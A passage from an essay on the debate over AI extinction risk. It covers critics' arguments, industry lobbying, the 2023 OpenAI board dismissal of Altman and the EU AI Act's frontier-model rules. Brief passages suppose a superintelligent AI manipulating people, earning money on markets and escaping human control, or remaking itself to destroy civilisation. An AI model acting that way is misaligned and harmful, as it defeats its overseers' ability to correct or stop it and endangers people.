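| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |

Even if every bill in the last two rows were about catastrophe, they would make up only 8.3 per cent of the total. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* uses a wider count of more than 1,000 bills and reports 301 on deepfakes, of which governors signed 68. By contrast, the first state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models came only in 2025, in California and New York, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. Both laws are mainly about transparency, which DAIR had also wanted.

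The pattern is similar at other levels of government. Biden's 2023 order had sections on civil rights, workers and privacy, and research on present harms helped inform the European Union's AI Act, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that, soon after the Bletchley summit, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

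These counts cannot show how many laws on discrimination there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also treat minor and major bills as equal. The critics have a stronger case about particular institutions than about legislatures. The Bletchley summit concentrated on catastrophic risk, as its organiser Matt Clifford admitted, and the British testing institute that came out of it dropped bias from its work in 2025. The institute had many of the government's scarcest experts, so losing their work on bias mattered. But ministers might have chosen its new focus on security even without any fear of superintelligence.

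Funding is harder to trace than legislation. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for organisations working on AI ethics, but the analysis they cite dates from 2023, too early to show any lasting effect. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and public benefits, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy had given CSET. Researchers in AI ethics may still have received less than they would have otherwise, or less than they needed, but so far nobody has shown that they lost money because of the alarm about extinction.

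### Whether fear is good for business

Some of the same critics suspected the companies' motives. When technology executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023, Dylan Baker of DAIR called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who had co-written DAIR's reply to the pause letter, as saying that companies use the term "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

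Fear may work as advertising for AI companies, as the *Los Angeles Times* had suspected of the extinction statement, and attract investors as well as customers. It may also help the companies postpone regulation. Alex Hanna and Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, complained that AI companies had made "toothless" voluntary promises to President Biden in summer 2023, in which they hinted at theoretical apocalyptic threats instead of dealing with wrongful arrests and wage theft. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

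The third possibility is regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it is meant to control. If a licence to train advanced AI cost $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with revenue of $1 billion would spend 1 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million could not pay. The big company might support the licence despite the cost, because it would face fewer competitors. Free open models might suffer most, since nobody earns enough from them to pay for compliance.

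Sam Altman's call for licences in May 2023 fits this account, since OpenAI was then the market leader and he was asking Congress to control who could enter the market. But he also told the senators that new rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and he suggested licensing only systems above a certain level of capability. The closest thing to binding federal rules that followed was Biden's reporting requirement, which was aimed mainly at the largest models and so burdened few companies besides OpenAI and its largest rivals.

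The industry never agreed on the message either. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licences a month after Altman proposed them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted to focus on current problems and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay on distraction, was a vice president at Google. Senior people at Meta and Google would have had no obvious reason to argue against doomsday talk if it were simply good marketing.

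OpenAI's lobbying after 2023 is also hard to explain as an attempt to capture regulators by frightening them. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, and argued that the federal government should handle such matters. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to protect AI companies from the growing number of state rules. A company that had spread fear to get strict rules on the largest models should have welcomed SB 1047, especially if its smaller rivals would have found the rules harder to meet.

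Critics can reply that the companies wanted the prestige of being regulated without the regulation. On this view, Altman lost nothing by supporting a licensing system that Congress was unlikely to create, and fought SB 1047 because it might have become law. That explains OpenAI's behaviour better than regulatory capture does. But legislators wrote SB 1047 because they took the danger seriously, so the fear produced the kind of law that OpenAI then had to oppose. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation, and note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the harm their products did.

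The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because an investor may want a more powerful AI, whereas no smoker wanted a deadlier cigarette. Swoboda and colleagues make a stronger point when they cite a 2024 complaint to American regulators, in which OpenAI employees alleged that restrictive contracts had discouraged them from reporting safety risks. A company can welcome vague talk about the power of future machines and still dislike specific warnings about its own. The advertising argument is therefore most convincing when applied to general statements such as the 22-word warning of 2023, which required nothing of the signatories.

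The critics sometimes had commercial ties of their own. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper cited in the pause letter, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter promoted priorities that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. She worked for Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and could have lost business if governments restricted them. Nobody has shown that this affected her judgment. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had less to gain from the alarm than the executives who signed alongside them.

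### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they think drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI):

- Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.
- Extropians, a group of transhumanists most active in the 1990s, expected technology to bring almost unlimited progress.
- Singularitarians believe that machines will surpass human intelligence, perhaps soon, and that people should try to make this go well.
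- Cosmists hope that humans or their successors will spread through space and merge with machines.
- Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists complete the list.

The claimed link to eugenics runs mainly through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the Eugenics Society two years later. Eugenicists tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that plans for enhanced humans and digital minds share the eugenicists' ambition to produce a superior kind of being and rest on similar assumptions about intelligence and who has more of it. Before they published this argument in full, Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported in 2023 that critics traced longtermism's historical roots to the eugenics movement. DAIR also objected that a footnote in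 the pause letter gave eugenics as an example of something only "potentially catastrophic", when it had already done great harm.

The label is meant to explain why some of the people most afraid of AGI are also trying to build it. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres argues that the people founding AGI companies and the people demanding a ban want the same future, in which "posthumans" colonise the universe and trillions of happy digital people live in computer simulations. They disagree about whether AGI will bring about that future or destroy it. Torres thinks that pursuing this utopia already hurts people, citing the Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour for sorting through violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

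Torres also objects to the wider meaning of "existential risk", which covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Nick Bostrom's estimate of that potential includes 10<sup>58</sup> simulated people. Someone who thinks it would be a terrible loss if those people never existed may accept enormous harm to prevent it. Torres cites Yudkowsky, who was asked how many deaths would be acceptable to stop AGI and replied that enough people should survive to rebuild the population.

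This is a useful warning about the wider definition, because a government that adopts it may accept a vision of the future that few voters share. But the definition is easy to change. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which they say is what people in the current debate usually mean. Someone can want to prevent extinction to save the 8 billion people now alive, without caring about simulated people.

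The historical connection to eugenics is weaker evidence than it seems. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two of the leading eugenicists, also developed much of the statistics that researchers now use to measure bias in algorithms, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. Gebru and Torres claim not only a shared origin but also that the old attitudes survive. Torres observes that writing about humanity's long-term future hardly ever considers what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want from it. This is a fair complaint about whose views count, but ignoring other cultures is not the same as practising eugenics.

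*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that some researchers, including some outside AI safety, think the TESCREAL charge conflates distinct ideas. The people grouped under the label disagree about what to do. Altman is building AGI, Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop, and many effective altruists give to malaria charities. If Altman and Yudkowsky share the same beliefs, something else must explain why they reached opposite conclusions, such as how dangerous each thinks AGI is.

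A more modest version of the thesis has good support. DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference on the Singularity. Open Philanthropy helped finance OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn helped finance Anthropic. People who thought AGI was possible and enormously important were more willing than most to fund it when the rest of the industry considered it fanciful. The label explains much less about the race since 2022. Google and Meta have ordinary commercial reasons to compete for a valuable technology, and many companies without a utopian philosophy have paid foreign contractors badly.

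### Where the critics dispute the danger itself

The danger could be real even if all three criticisms are correct. Scientists can be right about a danger even if it draws politicians' attention from other problems or a company exploits it to raise money. A person with strange hopes for the far future can be right that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent machine. Bristow and colleagues think one of the basic disagreements between the two camps is over how likely such a machine is to escape control, and that many of their other disputes, including those about money and good faith, follow from it.

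Some critics do address that question. Torres once found the arguments for an AI catastrophe somewhat convincing, but came to think that nobody had plausibly explained how a machine could kill everyone. Some people reply that a superintelligence would invent methods beyond human understanding. Torres thinks this reply is an appeal to magic, and that once people make it, nothing sensible can be said about what the machine would do.

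Richards and colleagues argue that machines depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a clever machine would have reason to keep people alive until the whole economy was automated. That would require great advances in robotics, and each step would give people a chance to stop. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligent machine might earn money on financial markets and manipulate people into giving it what it needed. They doubt that intervening late would work, because people would by then be trying to outwit something much cleverer than themselves. They find the earlier chances more promising, and point out that the pause letter was an attempt to use one.

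Without trying to settle how likely the danger is, Price argues that the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he suggests this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Even at that level, the expected loss among 8 billion people would be 800 lives. He concludes that *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be extremely confident to dismiss the warnings, and could not have had the expertise to justify that confidence.

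Torres objects that this kind of reasoning would also forbid people to sneeze if somebody claimed that the next sneeze might blow up the universe. Price replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Such estimates are opinions that cannot be checked against a record of past disasters, but unlike the claim about sneezing, they come from people who know the technology. Price's principle is a good reason for governments to investigate the danger, but it does not determine how much staff and budget a regulator should divert from work on discrimination or fraud.

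## Critics who see elite anxiety

Some critics accept that powerful or privileged people sincerely fear AI, but argue that the fear reflects these people's worries about their own position more than it reflects the evidence. This differs from accusing executives of lying about the danger to win customers. Some of these critics are describing billionaires, while others are describing professors, lawyers or senior officials, who have different things to lose.

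### Billionaires and strawberry fields

Kate Crawford, who later co-founded the AI Now Institute, published an early version of the claim in the *New York Times* in 2016. In a Twitter post copied in *Tweet from pennmkse*, she described her article as being about race, gender and "why billionaires fear the rise of an AI apex predator". Her idea was that people at the top of society picture the danger as something above them, while people lower down already face software that discriminates against them. That may well explain why a rich man overlooks biased software, which is unlikely to deny him a job or a loan. It doesn't explain as well why he would fear extinction more than other people do, since a machine that killed billionaires would presumably kill everyone else too.

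The science fiction writer Ted Chiang developed the idea much further in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He began with an example Elon Musk had given a journalist that year, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the whole surface of the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought most people would find this absurd, and he wondered why so many technologists did not. Perhaps, he suggested, they were used to organisations that behaved this way because they worked for them. Technology start-ups try to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors, with little attention to the damage. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

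Chiang found it odd that these imaginary machines could solve problems no human could, yet never asked whether their plan was a good idea. They lacked what psychologists call "insight", the ability to recognise such things about oneself. He then realised that corporations lack it too. The people who run them may have plenty, but the market does not reward them for using it. He concluded that Silicon Valley had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

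Chiang thought the doomsayers' fears were probably genuine but did not reflect a real threat. If warnings about AI were a trick to distract the public from what technology companies were doing, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI".

### A psychiatrist's reply

Four weeks later the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) on his blog Slate Star Codex, which is popular with rationalists. Chiang was accusing technologists of what psychologists call projection, or attributing one's own faults to something else. Alexander wrote that he was very reluctant to diagnose this in patients unless he knew them very well. In his example, a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she unconsciously hates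 them herself, then learns that the husband has been abusing them.

Alexander mainly objected that anyone can find resemblances like Chiang's. In his parody, physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists help science departments suck up resources that should go to the humanities. The comparison is silly but has the same form as Chiang's, and since black holes exist, a resemblance of this kind doesn't show that a belief is false.

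He agreed with Chiang that companies and superintelligent machines might have something in common. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A machine could likewise understand what people value and be indifferent to it. If so, Chiang's comparison makes the danger more plausible, because it shows that even an organisation made up entirely of people can pursue a narrow goal at others' expense. Some on the left have drawn this conclusion. A journalist argues in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, so people might find it harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange.

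Chiang said little in 2017 about whether the machines would be dangerous. He called superintelligence so poorly defined that one could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems that nobody else understands. He also pointed out that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself to play Go better than anyone, were no use for cooking scrambled eggs. In a later *New Yorker* article, he disputed the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. That argument concerns the danger itself, and its strength does not depend on Musk's interviews.

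Alexander also denied that the worry came from Silicon Valley, saying that philosophers and scientists had taken an interest first. He was right about the ideas, since Norbert Wiener's 1960 example of a bottle factory is very like Musk's example of a strawberry farm. But his claim was weaker if he meant that technology money arrived late, because internet fortunes had helped fund Yudkowsky's institute from the start.

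Wiener's example also fits Chiang's argument poorly, because Wiener was a university mathematician and had no start-up to project onto a machine. It fits better with Chiang's later, broader claim that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it.

### H. G. Wells and the fear of voters

The writer Kenan Malik connects fear of AI with fear of democracy. His Observer article *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (2024) begins with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the novel, atomic weapons small enough to carry in a handbag lead to a global war, which ends only when an enlightened elite imposes a world government. Egbert, the king of England, says, "The governed will show their consent by silence." Wells was writing when many educated people wondered whether it was safe to give working-class men and women the vote, and he thought the common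 man "a violent fool" in public affairs.

Malik sees the same attitude in the debate about AI. He uses "Egbert manoeuvre" to mean insisting that a technology is too dangerous for democratic control and should be left to a select few. His main evidence is a set of emails that OpenAI released in March 2024, after Musk sued it. In them, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that everyone should benefit from AI but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

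The emails show that OpenAI's founders planned to keep secrets while calling their organisation open. They do not show that the founders were afraid of voters, because companies have ordinary reasons to hide valuable research from competitors. The licensing plan that Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated privately in 2023 might have made a better example. But many of those most afraid of AI, including the people behind the pause letter, have wanted more public control than the companies have.

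Wells is an awkward example for Malik, who notes that the novel appeared 30 years before the Manhattan Project. Wells's contempt for voters may have influenced the remedy he proposed, but he was right to take atomic weapons seriously.

### Professionals and public intellectuals

Ahmed Bouzid's *Why The Elite Class Wants You to Fear AI* (2026) places the anxiety lower down the social scale, among roughly the most privileged tenth of the population. He argues that people used to need elite schooling, connections, capital and polished language to turn an idea into something real. A mediocre proposal in perfect business jargon could attract money while investors dismissed a clumsily worded good one. AI lowers these barriers. A single developer can now build a tool that helps gig workers track their income and taxes, and a warehouse worker who notices a flaw in the shift schedule can do something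 about it without hiring a consultant. Bouzid thinks the outcry about AI comes from the people whose advantages are disappearing.

A video described in Films For Action's *AI Panic Isn't New — or About AI* argues that automation is reaching professional work for the first time, and that the panic is louder than it was when machines replaced other workers because professionals shape public debate.

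These writers plausibly explain complaints about AI-generated essays, legal advice or illustrations. Turing teased intellectuals about much the same worry in 1951. But a lawyer worried about losing clients has no particular reason to believe that machines will exterminate humanity, and people developed that belief before machines could write a passable letter. Bouzid himself calls the public focus on AI's risks "justified", and thinks that AI in the hands of giant corporations will almost inevitably become a weapon of mass destruction.

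Other critics think people alarmed about AI have more to gain than to lose. The Spectator's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) calls the alarm an "elite boondoggle". The column discusses a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google X executive who now lectures on the dangers of AI. The columnist argues that predicting catastrophe lets a technology founder, a computer scientist or a failed politician start again as a public intellectual. In the columnist's view, high-status liberals applaud because the remedy is always more regulators, institutes and think tanks, which means more jobs for people like them.

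There is some truth in this, especially for people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy's grants had created jobs for people worried about AI, and a researcher who stopped worrying might have had to find other work. The explanation is less convincing for Geoffrey Hinton, whom the columnist also mentions, because he was already famous and gave up a job to speak out. The columnist also suggests that AI alarm appeared just as interest in climate alarm collapsed, but Hinton's warning came three years before the column, and Bostrom's book nine years before that.

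James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that by warning of catastrophe, the builders of AI present themselves as the only people fit to prevent it, which lets them ask for vast investment and little oversight. He calls the prophecy "a strategy for power". His best evidence is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had a duty to restrain him, but Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire him, and employees threatened to leave. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had opposed him left. O'Sullivan suggests that executives who wanted power only to keep humanity safe would not have treated the people appointed to check them this way.

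That episode is evidence about OpenAI's priorities in a crisis, but much weaker evidence about people who warned of the danger without running a company. O'Sullivan concedes that the theorists clarified questions of control that later proved useful.

### Elite panic

Sociologists use the term "elite panic" for something more specific than frightened elites, though it sounds made for this debate. The term came out of research on disasters, where officials often expect crowds to trample one another and loot shops. Researchers have found that people seldom behave like this. In an article on the subject, Clarke describes people who risk their lives to help others, and blames officials and films such as *Independence Day* for the idea that the public panics easily.

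Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, proposed three ways elites can relate to panic. Elites may fear that the public will panic, cause a panic, or panic themselves. Their examples included the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and they described their argument as "evocative, not definitive". Later writers have mostly focused on elites' fear of the public. The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* defines elite panic as "a fearful distrust of the populace". The writer Rebecca Solnit, in an interview excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Elite Panic*, said that disaster sociologists had developed "enormous confidence in human nature" and a deep distrust of institutional authority.

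The distrust can do damage. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the mayor authorised police and troops to kill looters, and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, officials took police away from rescue work to deal with reports of looting.

At least one critic of AI alarm has used the term in this sense. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and ways to enforce them, including licences. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning school fast.ai, argued as follows:

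1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
2. Companies can therefore prevent misuse only by keeping the full model to themselves and offering the public a restricted service.
3. People with the full model will be far more powerful than people without it.
4. Anyone who wants that power will try to get it, by theft, bribery or spending about $100 million to train a model of their own.

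He thought governments could stop this only by monitoring everybody's computers, and even then they might fail. He traced the approach to the belief that ordinary people are too wicked to be trusted with freedom, and cited the research on elite panic as evidence against that belief. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and let everyone have the models, so that defenders would be as well equipped as attackers.

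Howard fairly applies the research to officials who want to restrict access because the public might misuse AI. Biden's executive order of 2023, for example, defined dangerous models partly by whether they would help non-experts make weapons. But disaster research describes how most people behave, and the risk of misuse depends on the worst few. Suppose that 100 million people have an unrestricted model and one in a million would use it for mass murder. Those 100 people would hardly affect the relief effort after an earthquake, because millions of others would be helping. If the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, 100 might be far too many. Howard answers that AI would help people find weak points, such as machines that print DNA, which governments could then secure. That would work only if governments could secure them before somebody exploited one.

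Elite panic fits the fear of losing control of AI much less well, because people with this fear distrust the machine itself and would do so even if all its users meant well. They have also tended to publicise their fears, whereas officials in an elite panic usually withhold information. Zuckerberg came closer to that pattern. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might harm the world.

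The *Spectator*'s columnist uses "elite panic" loosely, to mean the alarm that he says greeted every new technology from the printing press to television. This usage resembles the third relationship Clarke and Chess described, in which elites themselves panic, but has little to do with the distrust of ordinary people that worries Howard.

### Whether elites worry more than other people

If anxiety about their own position makes elites fear AI, they should fear it more than people with less to lose. A comparison published by the Pew Research Center in 2025 found that American adults were much more likely than AI experts to say they felt more concerned than excited about AI. The experts, who had written for or presented at AI conferences, were much more hopeful about what it would do for the country. On this evidence, concern about AI is more common outside the elite that builds it.

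The comparison is less decisive than it looks. AI experts may be optimistic about AI because their careers depend on it, and they are a different elite from the lawyers and consultants Bouzid has in mind. And people who are "concerned" about AI may be thinking of jobs or privacy. A better test of his claim would compare people by income and education, and ask them specifically about extinction.

Elites might also have passed some of their fear on to the public, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines can slightly increase such fear. But people also have their own reasons for suspicion. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, quoted in the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, attributes public distrust to a decade of crises that technology helped to cause.

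Crawford's and Chiang's claims are about a much smaller group, and its members' opinions are on record. In late 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, by the journalist who wrote the *Jacobin* cover story, collected what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Most of them dismissed it or avoided the subject:

| Executive | Public position |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | In 2016, called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid |
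| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | In 2023, said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | In 2018, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | In 2023, said AI was "no different than how microwaves work" |
| Tim Cook, Apple | In 2023, called for regulation but did not answer a question about extinction |

Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Bill Gates signed the 2023 extinction statement, but he had not held a formal position at Microsoft since 2020. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed it. If men at the top of society naturally fear a new apex predator, it is strange that so few of them admitted it.

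Executives may have been more worried in private, since they have an obvious reason to play down a danger that could bring regulation. But the best-known report of an executive's private opinion suggests little anxiety. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly thought that AI might kill everyone and dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist", because he saw superintelligent machines as simply the next step in evolution.

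If fear of AI came from anxiety about losing one's position, it should also grow as a person acquires more to lose. Altman became less fearful as he gained more, at least until late 2024. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was running one of the most important companies in the world, and said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He may have changed his mind about the evidence, or frightening predictions may no longer have been useful to his company, and neither explanation requires him to have feared for his position.

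Washington has its sceptics too. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from CSIS, a leading security think tank, dismisses the existential threat as "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the latest in a series of panics, like the 1960s predictions of famine. It opens with a saying that a foolish thing is still foolish if 50 million people say it. Its author, a member of the policy elite, seems to have thought the fear was a popular delusion.

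Motives are also easy to find among the critics. Nadella and Huang make money from AI, and the humanities lecturer who says superintelligence is really a political question is claiming it for people with his own training. Alexander joked that a science fiction writer would naturally accuse others of peddling science fiction. *The Obsolete Newsletter* suggests paying more attention to people with technical knowledge and no stake in the answer, such as Yoshua Bengio, and notes that a conflict of interest does not by itself discredit an argument.

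### Why this danger got a hearing

The critics explain why AI risk got attention more persuasively than they explain why people believed in it. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) observes that a technology elite with "enormous power to shape the conversation" was amplifying the warnings. O'Sullivan says that talk of superintelligence spread because "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power", rather than because experts broadly agreed that it was the most urgent problem.

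The history supports much of this. Officials ignored Wiener's argument but acknowledged a similar one after Musk and Hawking had backed it, and by 2023 chief executives were discussing it in person with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Few of the workers O'Sullivan describes could expect such a meeting, though they have had much more direct experience of harm from AI. They include Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices dictate their movements, and hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse and sexual violence all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them out.

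Access probably also affected the proposed remedies. Howard notes that many of the people who wrote the white paper had connections with OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors. People who work with large models naturally think of standards for them, whereas warehouse workers would more likely have started with the right to challenge a decision made by software.

Money and access cannot explain everything, though. Bill Joy's White House connections did little for his warning in 2000, and even with Musk's and Hawking's support, there was no summit until people could use ChatGPT.

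## Legislation, opposing lobbies and loss of favour, late 2023 to 2025

On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the Bletchley summit ended, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and much of the technology industry blamed effective altruism for his dismissal. Over the next two years, legislators in Europe, California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI. The laws' supporters gave up some of their strictest demands to get them passed, and by 2025 they also faced a well-funded lobby and a hostile administration in Washington.

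### The OpenAI board

A non-profit's board controlled OpenAI's business and was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors' profits. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* explains that the board lost a commercial perspective in March 2023, when the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left. By November the board had three employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). Sutskever sided with the independent directors against Altman.

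Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) found "deep ties" to effective altruism among all three of OpenAI's independent directors. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET. McCauley, a scientist at RAND, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main organisations. D'Angelo's ties were weaker. He had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and voiced similar worries about AI. In September OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists, which is hard to reconcile with McCauley's seat on the Effective Ventures board.

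In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. This was so vague that people speculated, for example, that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. Toner denied this in an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Toner, Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, which was already discussing whether to dismiss him.

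The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal, which the new board may have welcomed, since it had already kept him. But Toner, who had no reason to help Altman, gave a similar account of the directors' motive.

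Later testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also supports this account. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the jury that he was honest. Much of the case against Altman therefore came from OpenAI's chief scientist, who had not made his career in effective altruist organisations.

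Safety still mattered to the directors. McCauley testified that they doubted whether the non-profit could oversee the business just as the stakes were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A director who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has more reason to worry about a chief executive who hides things. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That is a coherent position for a charity created to protect humanity, but it was unlikely to reassure employees, nearly all of whom threatened to leave for Microsoft.

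The episode hurt the movement's reputation among executives and investors. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared it to the collapse of FTX a year earlier. Semafor judged that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Even Jaan Tallinn, who had put millions into the movement's non-profits and into AI companies, said the world should not rely on such voluntary schemes. Open Philanthropy had made its 2017 grant to OpenAI largely to gain influence there, and the two directors closest to the movement had now lost their seats.

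There is less evidence of an immediate effect on officials, and some could draw the opposite lesson from the affair. Toner and McCauley (2024) argued in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, and that governments should regulate because its board had failed. This argument does not depend on whether Altman deserved to lose his job, because a board that employees and investors can overrule within days cannot restrain a company.

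### The European Union's rules on general-purpose models

On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, news emerged that France, Germany and Italy had agreed to resist binding rules for foundation models in the European Union's AI Act. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France hoped its start-up Mistral would compete with American companies, and Germany hoped the same of Aleph Alpha.

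The European Commission's original 2021 draft regulated AI according to its intended use. Software for choosing job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. This left a gap for systems with no particular use. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed new articles to fill it. In August the Future of Life Institute (2022) suggested a definition. A system that only spots skin cancer has one intended purpose, one that also spots potholes has two quite different purposes, and a general-purpose system can have many, including some that its maker never intended.

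By July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) wanted the EU AI Act to cover foundation models and generative AI, with assessments by outside bodies and a European AI Office. The institute could afford a long campaign. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that it had received over $600 million, mostly from Vitalik Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency. RCG, a Spanish-speaking group concerned with global catastrophic risks, asked for a stricter tier for "frontier models", initially defined by the computing power used to train them. It also wanted the AI Office to be independent and the rules to apply even to models that anyone could download.

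People who weren't worried about extinction also wanted to close the gap. The AI Now Institute published a brief by researchers including Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna, who argued that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and should not be exempt. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. Gebru and Hanna thought longtermism was dangerous, but on this question they asked European legislators for much the same thing as the Future of Life Institute did.

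In October 2023 Google (2023) argued in a lobbying paper that any extra tier should depend on what a model could do, not on computing power, the number of users or the training data. It wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. Google had a point about computing power, which is a crude measure of danger because engineers keep finding ways to get better results from less of it. But companies can calculate it before they start training, which was also true of the threshold in Biden's order. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by technology associations that November, complained that the proposals had unclear scopes and definitions.

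Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force the following August. It requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", a threshold a tenth as high as the one in Biden's executive order. The makers of these models must also:

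- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the models against theft and attack

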